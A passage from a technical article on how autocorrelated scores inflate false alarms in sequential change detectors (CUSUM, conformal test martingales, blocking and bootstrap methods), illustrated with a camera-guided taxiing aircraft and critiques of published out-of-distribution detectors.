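| −0.5 | 0.33 | 3,000 | 0.07% | 0.0001% |
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 5% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 667 | 11% | 4.6% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 333 | 26% | 22% |
| 0.9 | 19 | 53 | 65% | 78% |

Even φ = 0.2, which few engineers would notice in a plot, more than doubles the false-alarm rate of the mean test. Negative correlation, which occurs when the controller overshoots, makes false alarms rarer than the test was designed for, because high and low scores alternate and partly cancel in the sum. The threshold is then higher than necessary, so the test takes longer to detect a shift.

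For the CUSUM with allowance k and threshold h, treating the sum as a continuous path with long-run variance v gives

ARL ≈ (v/2k²) · (exp(2kh/v) − 1 − 2kh/v).

With k = 0.5 and h = 5, a common setting, the uncorrected one-sided ARL falls from 285 frames for independent scores to 16 at φ = 0.5, an 18-fold cut. Both numbers are too low because real scores carry the sum past the threshold in jumps. The usual correction for independent data adds 1.17 to h, which raises the ARL to 938. This is about right, since a worked example in JMP, a statistics package, shows the known two-sided ARL of 465.44 at this setting, and the one-sided ARL is twice that, about 931. Correlated scores need a larger correction because the sum usually crosses the threshold in the middle of a stretch of high scores. A correction of roughly 3.8 puts the ARL at φ = 0.5 near 90 frames, which makes the cut about tenfold.

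At φ = 0.9 the uncorrected formula fails. It predicts an alarm after 1.4 frames on average, although a single score would have to reach 5.5 to trigger one immediately. The diffusion argument works only when the threshold is high compared with how far the sum moves during one stretch of correlated scores.

Autocorrelation shortens the ARL by a larger factor when the intended ARL is longer. The threshold of 7.35 gave the taxiing aircraft an ARL of 10,000 frames, or about 17 minutes. At φ = 0.5, the corrected calculation gives about 200 frames, or about 20 seconds. Correlation at this level divides the exponent by three, which reduces the ARL more when the exponent is larger, and a longer ARL requires a larger exponent.

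### What earlier studies found

Statisticians in industrial quality control have studied the effect of autocorrelation on false alarms since the 1960s. Prajapati (2013), in *Performance of Conventional X-bar Chart for Autocorrelated Data Using Smaller Sample Sizes*, credits Goldsmith and Whitfield (1961) with showing that positive autocorrelation can raise the false-alarm rate of CUSUM charts and that negative autocorrelation lowers it. He also reports that Harris and Ross (1991) found the in-control ARL sensitive to autocorrelation for both CUSUM charts and charts of an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), which gives older observations progressively less weight.

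According to Chin's *Performance and Robustness of Control Charting Methods* (2008), Johnson and Bagshaw showed in 1974 that suitably scaled sums of autocorrelated data converge to a Wiener process, the standard model of a continuous random path. They used this to approximate the ARL of a one-sided CUSUM as h² divided by the long-run variance. The formula above reduces to theirs when the allowance is negligible, in which case the ARL falls only threefold at φ = 0.5 and 19-fold at φ = 0.9. *Modified Mixed Exponentially Weighted Moving Average-Cumulative Sum Control Charts for Autocorrelated Process* quotes their conclusion that the chart "is not robust".

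*The effect of serial correlation on the in-control average run length* (1996) later replaced the continuous path with a correlated random walk, which is closer to how the chart's statistic actually moves. The walk reflects off a floor and stops at a threshold. For cumulative score charts, a variant of CUSUM, this model gives a closed-form ARL that agrees well with simulations. The ARL falls steadily as positive correlation increases.

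*EWMA and CUSUM control charts in the presence of correlation* uses integral equations, Markov chains and simulation to compute ARLs for an autoregression observed with measurement error, which resembles the camera score. VanBrackle and Reynolds published work under the same title in 1997. According to Prajapati, they concluded that positive correlation may shorten the in-control ARL, speed up the detection of small and moderate shifts, and slow down the detection of large ones. Detecting small shifts faster is little advantage if the chart also gives more frequent false alarms.

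### Thresholds on single frames

A rule that raises an alarm whenever a single score lies more than three standard deviations from zero flags 0.27% of frames in the long run, whatever the value of φ, because that rate depends only on the distribution of one score. The correlation changes how the alarms are spaced. At φ = 0.9, a score more than three standard deviations above zero is followed by another about 45% of the time, so alarms come in clusters with longer quiet stretches between them.

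Zalewski (1995), in *Methods for Monitoring Process Control and Capability in the Presence of Autocorrelation*, calculated the effect for ARMA(1,1) data. He truncated the distribution of the process at the control limits to account for the absence of an alarm, calculated the distribution at the next step, and repeated this 30 times. He checked the resulting false-alarm rates against a million simulated runs. At φ = 0.95, the chance that the next observation triggers an alarm falls from 0.27% to 0.11% after one observation without an alarm, and to 0.074% after 30. From then on the average run length (ARL) is 1,358 observations, compared with 370 for independent data. The chance falls because an observation without an alarm is evidence that the process is near its centre, and a strongly correlated process takes time to move away. For an ARMA(1,1) process with the same φ but a weaker correlation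 between neighbouring observations, the ARL after 30 observations without an alarm was 849.

Mulder, Morris and Martin (2003), in *Computation of the Performance of Shewhart Control Charts*, found by a similar calculation that the ARL of a single-observation chart rises with the size of φ and does not depend on its sign. The sign does not matter because reversing every second score's sign turns φ into −φ but leaves every score as far from zero as before, so a two-sided limit produces alarms at the same frames. The same reversal would completely change a cumulative sum.

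To bring the ARL back to 370, Mulder and colleagues had to tighten the limits slightly, from 3.00 standard deviations to 2.98 at φ = 0.5 and 2.71 at φ = 0.9. Zalewski gives a limit of 2.51 for φ = 0.95, with run length counted from the end of 30 quiet observations. A CUSUM needs a much larger correction in the opposite direction.

These results conflict with the common warning that autocorrelation also causes frequent false alarms on single-observation charts, largely because of how engineers estimate the standard deviation. A popular method uses the average size of the difference between neighbouring observations, which positive correlation makes smaller. Zalewski cites a result by Maragah and Woodall that this method then estimates σ√(1 − φ) instead of σ. At φ = 0.5, limits meant to lie at three standard deviations lie at 2.12, and the chart flags 3.4% of healthy frames instead of 0.27%.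 At φ = 0.9 it flags 34%. An engineer can avoid this error by using the ordinary sample standard deviation of a long calibration record. This does not fix a CUSUM, because autocorrelation raises its false-alarm rate even when the scores are scaled correctly.

A single-frame threshold is fairly safe under dependence, but it detects small faults poorly. If the mean score rises by one standard deviation, a limit at three standard deviations flags only about 2.3% of frames. CUSUM is good at finding such a shift because it accumulates scores across frames, but this also makes it vulnerable to correlation.

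### Raising the threshold

The least complicated repair keeps the CUSUM and raises h until the ARL is long enough again. For an ARL of 10,000 frames with k = 0.5, the corrected diffusion formula gives thresholds of about 18.5 at φ = 0.5 and 80 at φ = 0.9, compared with 7.35 for independent scores. After the mean shifts to 1, the sum climbs by half a unit per frame, so the detection delay grows roughly as follows:

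| φ | Threshold h | Delay in frames | Delay at ten frames a second | Distance taxied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.35 | 15 | 1.5 seconds | 7 metres |
| 0.5 | 18.5 | 37 | 3.7 seconds | 19 metres |
| 0.9 | 80 | 160 | 16 seconds | 80 metres |

Dividing the scores by their long-run standard deviation, with k and h unchanged, restores the ARL in the diffusion approximation. However, this is equivalent to raising both the allowance and the threshold, and at φ = 0.9 the allowance on the original scale becomes 2.18. A shift of 1 is smaller than that, so the sum keeps falling back towards zero and the test will hardly ever detect the fault. Johnson and Bagshaw's adjustment, which multiplies the threshold by the long-run standard deviation, suits a chart with a negligible allowance. With a fixed allowance and a long ARL, the threshold has to grow roughly in proportion to the long-run variance.

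Most of the extra delay comes from the data itself, so a better test would not remove it. For a long ARL of A, Polunchenko and Raghavan give the smallest achievable delay as about log A divided by the information that each observation provides about the change. For a lasting shift in the mean, autocorrelation divides this information by (1 + φ)/(1 − φ). Raising the threshold multiplies the delay by the same factor, so to a first approximation the test is still as fast as one that uses the correct likelihood ratio. Simulations in Chin show that autocorrelation also slows detection in charts that use a correct model. With the in-control ARL fixed at 500, an optimally tuned EWMA of residuals took 28 observations to detect a shift of half a standard deviation in independent data. At φ = 0.9, it took 130 observations to detect a slightly larger shift, about 0.65 standard deviations of the observations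 (1.5 standard deviations of the underlying noise).

*Changepoint Detection for Dependent Gaussian Sequences* (Ellens, Kuhn and colleagues, 2018) limits the probability of a false alarm in each window of fixed length, much as Lai's criterion does. It does so because several false alarms at once could overwhelm the staff of a hospital that monitors many patients. Within a window, the method computes a likelihood ratio for every possible time of the change, using the full pattern of correlations, and approximates the small probability that the ratio crosses its threshold when no change has occurred. The threshold varies with the candidate time so that each candidate is about equally likely to cause a false alarm. In simulations that included shifts in the mean of ARMA processes, the method performed well overall.

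All such adjustments depend on knowing the correlation, and the long-run variance is very sensitive to φ when φ is near 1. An engineer who estimates 0.87 when the truth is 0.90 will use a long-run variance of 14.4 instead of 19. By the corrected formula, the threshold is then about 64 and the ARL is above 4,000 frames but less than half the designed value. An error of 0.03 is ordinary for an estimate from 200 frames, or 20 seconds of data. Chin notes that many authors regard sensitivity to errors in the time-series model as one of the most serious shortcomings of charts for autocorrelated data. The sensible precaution is to set the threshold for the largest plausible φ and accept the longer delay.

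### Sampling faster

*Influence of the sampling interval, decision limit and autocorrelation* finds that a monitor using a one-sided CUSUM chart need not sample slowly enough to avoid correlation. Shortening the interval between observations and raising the threshold to match can cut the rate of false alarms considerably without changing the rate of valid ones, even if the shorter interval introduces moderate autocorrelation.

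The effective sample size explains this. If the monitor of the taxiing aircraft reads one frame every ten seconds, the correlation φ between successive scores is only about 0.001, and a minute supplies six nearly independent scores. With one frame every two seconds, φ rises to 0.25, but the 30 scores in a minute still carry as much information as 18 independent ones. The designer can then set a threshold that triples the exponent of the ARL for the same delay in seconds. For a delay of one minute and a shift of 1, the exponent rises from about 3 to about 9. At ten frames a second the effective number is still only 20.8, so nearly all of the gain comes before the correlation gets strong. To get this gain, the designer has to raise the threshold with the sampling rate, because keeping the old threshold raises the false-alarm rate instead.

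### When no threshold is high enough

The reasoning about faster sampling and higher thresholds holds only if the correlation between errors falls to zero as they get further apart. With the constant shift from a dirty lens, described earlier, any two errors from one run have a correlation of 0.5. The long-run variance is therefore infinite, and the effective sample size for the average over all runs never exceeds 2, however many frames a run contains.

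A dirty lens, like a wet day, doesn't count as a change if dirty lenses were as common in the calibration runs as in later ones, so an alarm about one is false. The part of the score that stays constant within a run has a standard deviation of 0.71 across runs, so in about 24% of healthy runs it exceeds the CUSUM's allowance of 0.5. In those runs the sum rises on average with every frame until the alarm sounds or the run ends. Raising the threshold delays the alarm but can't prevent it if the run is long enough.

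## Tests of exchangeability applied to consecutive frames

If a constant shift, such as one caused by a dirty lens, is all that the errors of a run have in common, shuffling the frames leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The null hypothesis of exchangeability then holds however large the shift is, so a test that compares the run only with itself keeps its false-alarm guarantee. This is true for any distribution of scores. But exchangeability rules out correlation that fades as the time between frames grows, which is the kind that inertia and feedback produce.

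### How a conformal test martingale works

The standard test of this type is the conformal test martingale. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Betting on Moments*, describes its steps. The monitor first gives each frame a nonconformity score, which is higher the stranger the frame looks. It then ranks the new score α_n among all n scores so far and converts the rank into a p-value:

p_n = (number of scores above α_n + τ_n × number of scores equal to α_n) / n.

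The new score counts as equal to itself, and τ_n is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties and lets the p-value fall between multiples of 1/n. A record high score therefore gets a p-value below 1/n, and a record low gets one above 1 − 1/n.

If the scores are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. They are uniform because the newest of n scores is equally likely to have any rank. They are independent because that rank gives no information about the order in which the earlier scores arrived.

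The gambler bets against this uniformity. Before each frame, the gambler picks a nonnegative betting function f whose average over the interval from 0 to 1 is 1. The wealth is then multiplied by f(p_n), where p_n is the new p-value. A simple choice is f(p) = 1 + ε(p − ½), which increases the wealth when p is above ½ if ε is positive, and when p is below ½ if ε is negative. The Simple Jumper, a common scheme, divides the money among five accounts with values of ε from −1 to 1. Before each frame, it takes a fixed share from every account and spreads the total evenly over all five, so it can adapt if the p-values switch from mostly high to mostly low, or the reverse. As for any test martingale, the alarm threshold is 1/α, which is 100 for a PFA of at most 1%.

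The gambler sees only the ranks because bets on the data themselves cannot make money. Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2021) prove this for coin tosses in *Testing exchangeability*. The null contains coins of every bias, and the gambler's wealth must not grow on average under any of them. One of these coins nearly always lands heads, so a head must not increase the wealth. The same argument applies to tails, so the wealth can never rise. Using ranks avoids this by withholding part of the data from the gambler.

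### Ten frames from a healthy loop

The table shows ten made-up scores from an unchanged loop with φ = 0.9. The record starts empty, and τ_n is fixed at ½ for simplicity. The gambler expects each p-value to fall on the same side of ½ as the last one, and so uses ε = −1 after a low p-value and ε = 1 after a high one.

| Frame | Score | Rank from the top | p-value | Factor | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
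| 1 | 0.20 | 1 of 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 1 of 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 1 of 3 | 0.17 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 2 of 4 | 0.38 | 1.13 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 1.03 | 1 of 5 | 0.10 | 1.40 | 2.10 |
| 6 | 1.10 | 1 of 6 | 0.08 | 1.42 | 2.98 |
| 7 | 0.47 | 6 of 7 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 2.13 |
| 8 | 0.03 | 8 of 8 | 0.94 | 1.44 | 3.05 |
| 9 | −0.32 | 9 of 9 | 0.94 | 1.44 | 4.41 |
| 10 | −0.42 | 10 of 10 | 0.95 | 1.45 | 6.40 |

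Neighbouring frames that are similar get similar ranks, so a run of low p-values is followed by a run of high ones. The gambler loses only in frame 7, where the scores change direction, and has more than six times the original stake after one second of healthy data.

Once the record is long, the p-value at φ = 0.9 stays on the same side of ½ from one frame to the next 86% of the time, compared with 50% if the frames were exchangeable. This gambler's wealth then typically grows by about 20% per frame and passes 100 after about 25 frames. At φ = 0.5, it takes about 60 frames. A gambler who knew φ and bet optimally would need about 6 frames at φ = 0.9, 32 at φ = 0.5, and 230, or 23 seconds, at φ = 0.2.

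Some betting schemes don't profit from the runs. Always betting with f(p) = ½p^(−½), which favours small p-values, typically loses about 18% of the wealth per frame on a long healthy record, whatever the value of φ, because the long-run distribution of the p-values remains uniform. The PFA can still exceed its bound, since a long run of small p-values may raise the wealth to the threshold before the losses accumulate.

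### Correct about exchangeability, wrong about a shift

An alarm in this example would correctly reject exchangeability, but it would be a false alarm for the operator, because an unchanged loop can produce scores that are not exchangeable. Exchangeable scores have the same correlation at every distance, whereas the first-order autoregression has correlation φ between neighbours and φ² two frames apart. These are equal only if φ is 0 or 1. In the simple steering loop, where φ = 1 − k, the positions of a steered aircraft are exchangeable only if the gain k is exactly 1. Ramdas and colleagues prove a similar result for sequences of zeros and ones. If each term depends on a fixed number of earlier terms, the sequence is exchangeable only if its terms are all equal or are independent draws from one distribution.

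Statisticians have built tests to detect this dependence. The e-process of Ramdas and colleagues divides the average likelihood of the data over all first-order Markov chains by the likelihood under the best-fitting coin. For the sticky coin, which repeats its last toss with probability 0.9, the logarithm of this ratio grows by about 0.37 per toss, minus a penalty that grows only with the logarithm of the number of tosses. The ratio reaches the threshold for a PFA of 1% after a few dozen tosses.

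That e-process works for coin tosses and other data with a few possible values. For continuous scores, *Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting* (Saha and Ramdas, 2023) reveals the data two at a time without their order, and the gambler bets on which came first. Under exchangeability, each order has probability ½. Suppose the last score was 1.0, the next two are 0.8 and 0.1 in unknown order, and the gambler believes φ is 0.9. The autoregressive model then gives a probability of 88% that 0.8 came first. The bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.76 if 0.8 came first and by 0.24 otherwise.

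The gambler does not need to know φ in advance and can estimate it from earlier pairs. Saha and Ramdas prove that the wealth grows exponentially on every stationary normal autoregression except the one with φ = 0. They also ran the test on four years of hourly air-quality measurements from a Beijing station, and the evidence against exchangeability grew for all six pollutants. This would be expected even from a working instrument, because polluted hours tend to follow polluted hours and the seasons differ.

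These theorems imply that a monitor using such a test has a PFA of 1 when the loop's data are autocorrelated. The test is certain to detect the autocorrelation eventually, so it is certain to raise an alarm even if the loop has not changed. More data makes a false alarm more likely, because the correlation is real and the evidence for it keeps accumulating.

According to Saha and Ramdas, nobody had proved a comparable result for conformal test martingales. In their simulations, pairwise betting gained evidence faster than the Simple Jumper on three of four Markov chains. A conformal monitor may therefore run for some time on correlated frames without an alarm, but this would be because of poor bets, not its guarantee. An engineer can use this sensitivity before deployment by running such a test on a healthy record. An alarm there is a warning that the guaranteed false-alarm rate will not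 hold in service.

### Several samples from one frame

*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) presents two detectors for a simulated car that brakes for a stopped vehicle. The first uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a distribution of codes and can generate variants of the image from codes drawn from that distribution. For each camera frame, the detector generates N variants, usually between 5 and 20, and scores each by its squared difference from the frame. It compares each score with those of 2,040 calibration images to get a p-value, then combines the N p-values into a martingale for that frame alone.

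Cai and Koutsoukos state that the N variants are exchangeable and conclude that their p-values are independent and uniform. The variants are exchangeable with one another, but the theorem also requires them to be exchangeable with the calibration images. They are not, because all N come from the same frame. If that frame contains something the network reproduces badly, all N errors are large. Suppose a healthy frame is among the strangest 5% and its ten variants all get a p-value of 0.05. The martingale for that frame is then about 2,100. Fewer than one healthy frame in 2,000 should reach that value according to the theorem, but about one in 20 does if variants of a frame always have nearly equal errors.

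However, the detector does not rely on the theorem for its alarm threshold. It feeds the logarithm of each frame's martingale into a CUSUM, which brings back the dependence between frames. In one setting, the allowance was 6 and the threshold 156. If all ten variants of a frame get the smallest nonzero p-value, 1/2,040, the logarithm is about 44, so five such frames in a row set off an alarm, which takes a quarter of a second at the simulation's 20 frames a second. Cai and Koutsoukos show a healthy run in which the network reconstructed a speed-limit sign inaccurately, which made the p-values small until the car had passed the sign.

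The second detector computes one p-value per frame and multiplies bets based on these p-values over a sliding window of 5 to 20 consecutive frames. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that the inputs are correlated over time and that a martingale over the whole sequence would keep increasing even without a shift. They argue that a short window can count as exchangeable if frames arrive much faster than the system evolves, because consecutive frames then differ mainly by random noise.

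Under this argument, the frames are exchangeable with one another, but again not with the calibration images. Nearly identical frames share a large component, just like the errors of a run with a dirty lens. In the lens example, half of the score's variance was constant within each run. If that constant part is one standard deviation high and the monitor ranks scores against a fixed record from many other runs, a gambler who bets on low p-values with ε = −1 reaches a wealth of 100 after about 25 frames. It is also doubtful that the frames in longer windows are nearly identical, because the car starts braking from about 27 metres per second and can travel more than 25 metres in 20 frames.

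Out of 200 simulated episodes, 108 had no more rain than the training data. Each detector raised a false alarm in none, one or two of these 108, depending on the settings. The average delay in detecting heavier rain was between 12 and 21 frames. The low false-alarm counts are weak evidence about whether the guarantee holds, because Cai and Koutsoukos chose the thresholds by searching for settings with an average delay below 25 frames, apparently on the same 200 episodes. One episode they describe in detail lasted seven seconds. If the others were about as long, the 108 add up to less than 13 minutes of driving, and even zero false alarms in that time would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of 14 an hour.

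One result suggests that the exchangeability assumption failed. With windows of 20 frames and a threshold of 16, which appears to refer to the logarithm of the martingale, one healthy episode led to an alarm. If the assumption held, the chance of any alarm in about 15,000 healthy frames would be below 0.2%. (There is another possible cause. The detector's p-value formula leaves out the new score itself, so it can return a p-value of zero, which makes the martingale infinite.)

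### Scoring whole windows

Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues (2022), in *CODiT*, test each window of consecutive frames as a unit to catch faults that no single frame reveals, such as a skidding car or a camera stuck on one image. They train a network on normal driving to recognise how a window has been altered, for example by reversing the frames, shuffling them or skipping every second one. An unusually large error then suggests that the window's frames do not follow one another in the normal way. The detector ranks this error among those of calibration windows to get a p-value.

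The guarantee assumes that the test window and the calibration windows are independent draws from one distribution. It allows any dependence between frames within a window, which is an improvement on the frame-level tests. But consecutive windows of the same drive are not independent, and if the monitor moves forward one frame at a time, they share all but one of their frames.

Dependence between neighbouring windows matters less here than it would for a martingale, because the bound applies to each window separately. If the calibration windows come from enough independent runs, the test flags at most a fraction ε of healthy windows on average, and the dependence affects only how the alarms cluster, as with thresholds on single frames. But the bound limits neither the PFA nor the chance of an alarm during a run. At ε = 0.01 and ten windows a second, it permits an average of six false alarms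 a minute.

CODiT also uses Fisher's method to combine several p-values for the same window, one for each of several randomly chosen changes. This method multiplies the p-values and computes the probability of a product that small or smaller if they were independent. The p-values can be dependent even when the changes are chosen independently, because they all describe the same window. If a healthy window gets 0.05 five times, the combined p-value is about 0.0009. In the extreme case where the five p-values always agree, one healthy window in 20 would get a combined p-value that low or lower.

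Kaur and colleagues use ROC curves and the true negative rate at a 95% true positive rate to compare the detectors on the stuck-camera fault. Both show how well a detector separates normal windows from faulty ones, but not how often it would raise an alarm during an unshifted drive.

### What a model-free guarantee covers

Defenders of conformal tests point out that the tests' validity does not depend on a model of the data. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach explain in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) that the guarantee comes from the calibration procedure, not from the scoring model. A poor scoring network slows the detection of shifts but doesn't cause more false alarms. Likewise, Saha and Ramdas use the autoregressive model only to choose bets, so the PFA bound still holds if the model is wrong, though the test has less power.

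Using ranks is a considerable advantage for camera data because the test then doesn't require knowing the distribution of the scores. A neural network's scores can have heavy tails or several peaks, and a CUSUM threshold computed for normal scores may then be far off. Ranks don't remove the dependence between consecutive frames, however, because a score that wanders slowly also has a rank that wanders slowly. Exchangeability is itself a strong assumption about time, and Hennhöfer and colleagues acknowledge that serial dependence violates it. They regard this as a limitation of the classical methods only and refer to extensions that relax the assumption.

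The theorem requires each new score to join the record. The usual practice, followed by Cai and Koutsoukos and by Kaur and colleagues, is to compare every new score with a fixed calibration set, which weakens the guarantee slightly even for independent data. As Hennhöfer and colleagues note, p-values that share a calibration set depend on one another, since a set that happens to contain few high scores makes all later p-values too small. The effect is minor with thousands of independent calibration images but can be large when the images come from only a few runs.

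The tests can also miss a real change. Exchangeability implies uniform p-values, but the converse is false. In *Conformal Blindness*, Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) scores pairs (x, y) by the probability density of y given x. When the means of two standard normal variables with correlation ½ moved from (0, 0) to (2, 2), the martingale rose above 10^255. When they moved ten times as far in x, to (20, 10), it did not grow, because the distribution of y given x was unchanged.

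For the aircraft, this insensitivity can be an advantage. Let x be the surveyed position and y the network's estimate. If the crew chooses a new line to follow, the means of both x and y move, but the distribution of y given x stays the same, and the test correctly gives no alarm. A slipped camera changes y for a given x, which the test can detect. The choice of score can prevent false alarms caused by where the controller takes the aircraft, but it does not remove the autocorrelation of the perception errors.

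### Faster conformal detection

Recent work has made conformal tests quicker and more versatile, but they still assume exchangeability or independence. In *Betting on Moments*, Hallberg Szabadváry replaces the straight-line bets of the Simple Jumper with polynomials, so the gambler can also profit from a change in the spread or skewness of the p-values. He points out that the gambler could become very rich if the p-values are dependent, even though the test is meant to detect shifts. More flexible bets also give the gambler more ways to profit from dependence in a healthy loop, such as spells of unusually large errors in both directions.

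Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, assume independent observations throughout, with one unknown distribution before the change and another after it. They show that the detection delay of a standard conformal martingale can grow in proportion to the time before the change, because it is a single bet that runs from the first frame. Like Shin and colleagues, they therefore start new bets at every frame. With a bound on the ARL, the delay is then asymptotically the shortest possible. In one simulation with a PFA limit of 5%, the new method was up to about 350 times faster than the standard one.

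The ARL version also limits early false alarms. If the guaranteed ARL is γ, the chance of a false alarm within the first m frames is at most m/γ. For γ = 10,000, that is at most 10% in the first 1,000 frames. This bound, like the ARL bound, requires independent and uniform p-values.

When a test starts new bets at every frame in a closed loop, earlier losses do not offset what the new bets gain from a run of similar p-values. For example, the CUSUM version with a guaranteed average run length (ARL) of 10,000 frames and bets suited to a rise of 1 in the mean of normal scores behaves, on a long record, like an ordinary CUSUM with k = 0.5 and a threshold of ln 10,000 ≈ 9.2. The corrected diffusion formula gives it an ARL of only about 400 frames, or 40 seconds, at φ = 0.5.

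## Blocks, gaps and thinning

Frames from one run can be nearly independent if enough time passes between them. A monitor that skips frames can therefore use a test designed for independent data, and the engineer can calculate how much the remaining dependence adds to the false-alarm probability. By this calculation, the gaps must be much longer than the correlations alone suggest, so what the monitor does with the skipped frames matters.

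### m-dependence and mixing

A sequence is m-dependent if stretches more than m steps apart are independent. The machine operator described earlier, who corrects every error in full, produces such a sequence with m = 1. Each part's error is d_{t+1} − d_t, which shares a term only with the errors of its two neighbours, so keeping every second part gives exactly independent data. The camera's estimates are also 1-dependent when the controller has a gain of 1 and the perception errors are independent. At a gain of 0.1, the correlation at distance g is 0.9^g, which never reaches zero, so the estimates are not m-dependent for any m.

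The mixing coefficient β(g) covers such cases. It compares a real healthy record with one spliced from two independent healthy runs, the first supplying the frames up to t and the second the frames from t + g onwards. β(g) is the total variation distance between the spliced and real records, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event, for the worst choice of t. *Estimating β-mixing coefficients* (2011) loosely describes it as the distance between the true joint distribution and one in which variables g steps apart are independent. A value of 0 means independence, and a value of 1 means that some event distinguishes the two records with certainty. A sequence is β-mixing if β(g) falls to zero as g grows.

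For the normal autoregression, β(g) is close to φ^g/π for large g and never exceeds φ^g. The calculations below use the round figure β(g) = 0.9^g for the aircraft at a gain of 0.1.

### The blocking bound

Suppose the monitor keeps N blocks of frames and ignores the frames between them, so that each block starts g frames after the previous one ends. Now replace the last block with an independent copy. This changes the probability of any event by at most β(g). Replacing the block before it costs at most another β(g), and after N − 1 replacements all the blocks are independent. The kept blocks therefore differ from independent blocks by at most (N − 1)β(g) in total variation. An alarm is an event like any other, so a test with a false-alarm probability of α on independent blocks has a false-alarm probability of at most

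α + (N − 1)β(g)

on the real ones. The frames within a block can depend on one another in any way, as long as the test treats each block as a unit.

The method comes from Yu (1994). *Rates of Convergence for Empirical Processes of Stationary Mixing Sequences* coupled a dependent sequence with independent blocks so that classical theory could be applied to them. *Statistical Properties of Deep Neural Networks with Dependent Data* (2024) states the bound for the probability of an event and builds the coupling with Berbee's lemma. The lemma gives a set of independent blocks that is identical to the real set except with probability (N − 1)β(g). The bound follows because the test makes the same decision on both sets whenever they are identical.

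If an engineer plans for 100,000 blocks and allows the dependence to add 0.01 to the false-alarm probability, β(g) must be at most about 10^−7, which requires a gap of 153 frames. At ten frames a second, that gap lasts 15.3 seconds, in which the aircraft taxis 77 metres, and 100,000 single-frame blocks would take almost 18 days of taxiing. A single run of 100 seconds has far fewer blocks, so a gap of 69 frames is enough. The monitor then uses only 15 of the 1,000 frames, although the full record was equivalent to about 53 independent ones. With a gain of 0.5, β(g) is at most 0.5^g, so a gap of 24 frames is enough for the 100,000 blocks.

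The gap is long because the bound covers every possible test. The correlation drops below 0.05 after 29 frames. At that spacing, the earlier formula gives a PFA of about 1.5% instead of 1% for the betting test on autoregressive scores, while the blocking bound for 100,000 blocks is in the thousands and so puts no limit on the PFA. An engineer who trusts the autoregressive model can therefore use a gap about a fifth as long.

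### Runs of unlimited length

With a fixed gap, the bound grows with every block. With a gap of 153 frames, the bound passes 1 after about ten million blocks, so it cannot limit the probability that a false alarm ever occurs. It still gives a lower bound on the ARL. If α is 0.01 over 100,000 blocks, the chance of a false alarm within those blocks is at most 0.02, so the ARL is at least 98,000 blocks.

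A better proof could not supply the missing PFA guarantee. Every g-th frame of an autoregression is itself an autoregression, with correlation φ^g. The pairwise bets of Saha and Ramdas will eventually detect any such correlation, however small, so their PFA on the thinned frames is 1. With a gap of 22 frames, where the correlation is just below 0.1, a gambler who knew φ would typically multiply the stake by 100 after about 950 kept frames, or 35 minutes. With a gap of 153 frames it would take about 450 million years, so at that spacing the problem is only theoretical.

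Gaps that grow over time bound the PFA. If g_j is the gap after block j, the dependence adds at most the sum of all β(g_j) to it, however long the run lasts. Choosing each gap so that β(g_j) ≤ 0.01/(j(j + 1)) keeps this sum below 0.01. With β(g) = 0.9^g, this requires a gap of 51 frames after the first block, 132 after the hundredth and 263 after the hundred-thousandth. Reading 100 single frames this way takes about 19 minutes. A fixed gap takes 14.5 minutes, but its bound holds only for those 100 frames.

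Slower mixing requires much longer gaps. If β(g) were 1/g², the gap after block j would have to be about 10j frames, so the gap after the hundredth block would last about 100 seconds.

### Single frames, batch means and whole blocks

Keeping one frame per gap discards most of the data. The monitor can instead keep a longer block and use either the average of its scores, called a batch mean, or every score. The table compares these choices for an hour of taxiing at φ = 0.9, with the gap set so that dependence adds at most 0.01. The full hour of 36,000 frames is equivalent to about 1,895 independent frames for detecting a lasting shift in the mean. The last column gives the typical time a betting test needs to multiply its stake by 100 if the mean rises by 1 just as a block begins.

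| Data kept | Gap in frames | Share of the information | One new value every | Time to detect a shift of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single frames | 100 | 19% | 10 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Means of 100 frames | 94 | 57% | 19 seconds | 29 seconds |
| Means of 1,000 frames | 77 | 93% | 108 seconds | 100 seconds |

Long blocks with short gaps retain nearly all the information. *Fourier analysis of serial dependence measures* (2017) uses this arrangement in its proofs and credits it to Arcones and Yu. But very long blocks delay a monitor's alarm, since no result is available until the block ends. Blocks of about ten seconds work best here.

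Keeping all 100 scores in a block instead of their mean raises the share of the information only from 57% to 61%. The advantage is greater for other kinds of change. When the camera mount slips by 1 metre, the temporary jump in the estimates adds at most 10 centimetres to a mean of 100 frames, but the full block still contains the jump. If the jump falls in a gap, the monitor may miss it either way. With blocks of 100 frames and gaps of 94, 48% of slips would happen in a gap.

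If the blocks and gaps are equally long, a second test can use the frames in the gaps, which the first test ignores. If each test has a level of α/2, the chance that either raises a false alarm on independent blocks is at most α, however the two tests depend on each other. The mixing penalty applies to both tests.

Some work on conformal prediction uses blocks only in the proofs. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) keeps all the calibration data and applies Bernstein's inequality, a bound on averages of independent variables, to the block averages to show that an average over a mixing record is close to its expected value with high probability. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) gives a similar argument. These results show how much a guarantee weakens when the procedure stays the same. It can weaken a lot when frames are strongly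 correlated.

### Block and wild bootstraps

Bootstrap methods also use every frame, and they work for kernel two-sample tests, which can detect almost any change in the distribution of single frames. A kernel k(x, y) measures how similar two frames are. The test statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is computed from the average similarity within the reference data plus the average within the new data minus twice the average between the two. With a suitable kernel, its population value is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

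The difficulty is setting the threshold. The usual method for independent data shuffles all the frames many times, recomputes the statistic each time and takes the 95th percentile of the results. When neighbouring frames are correlated, shuffling destroys that correlation, so the shuffled statistics vary too little and the threshold is too low.

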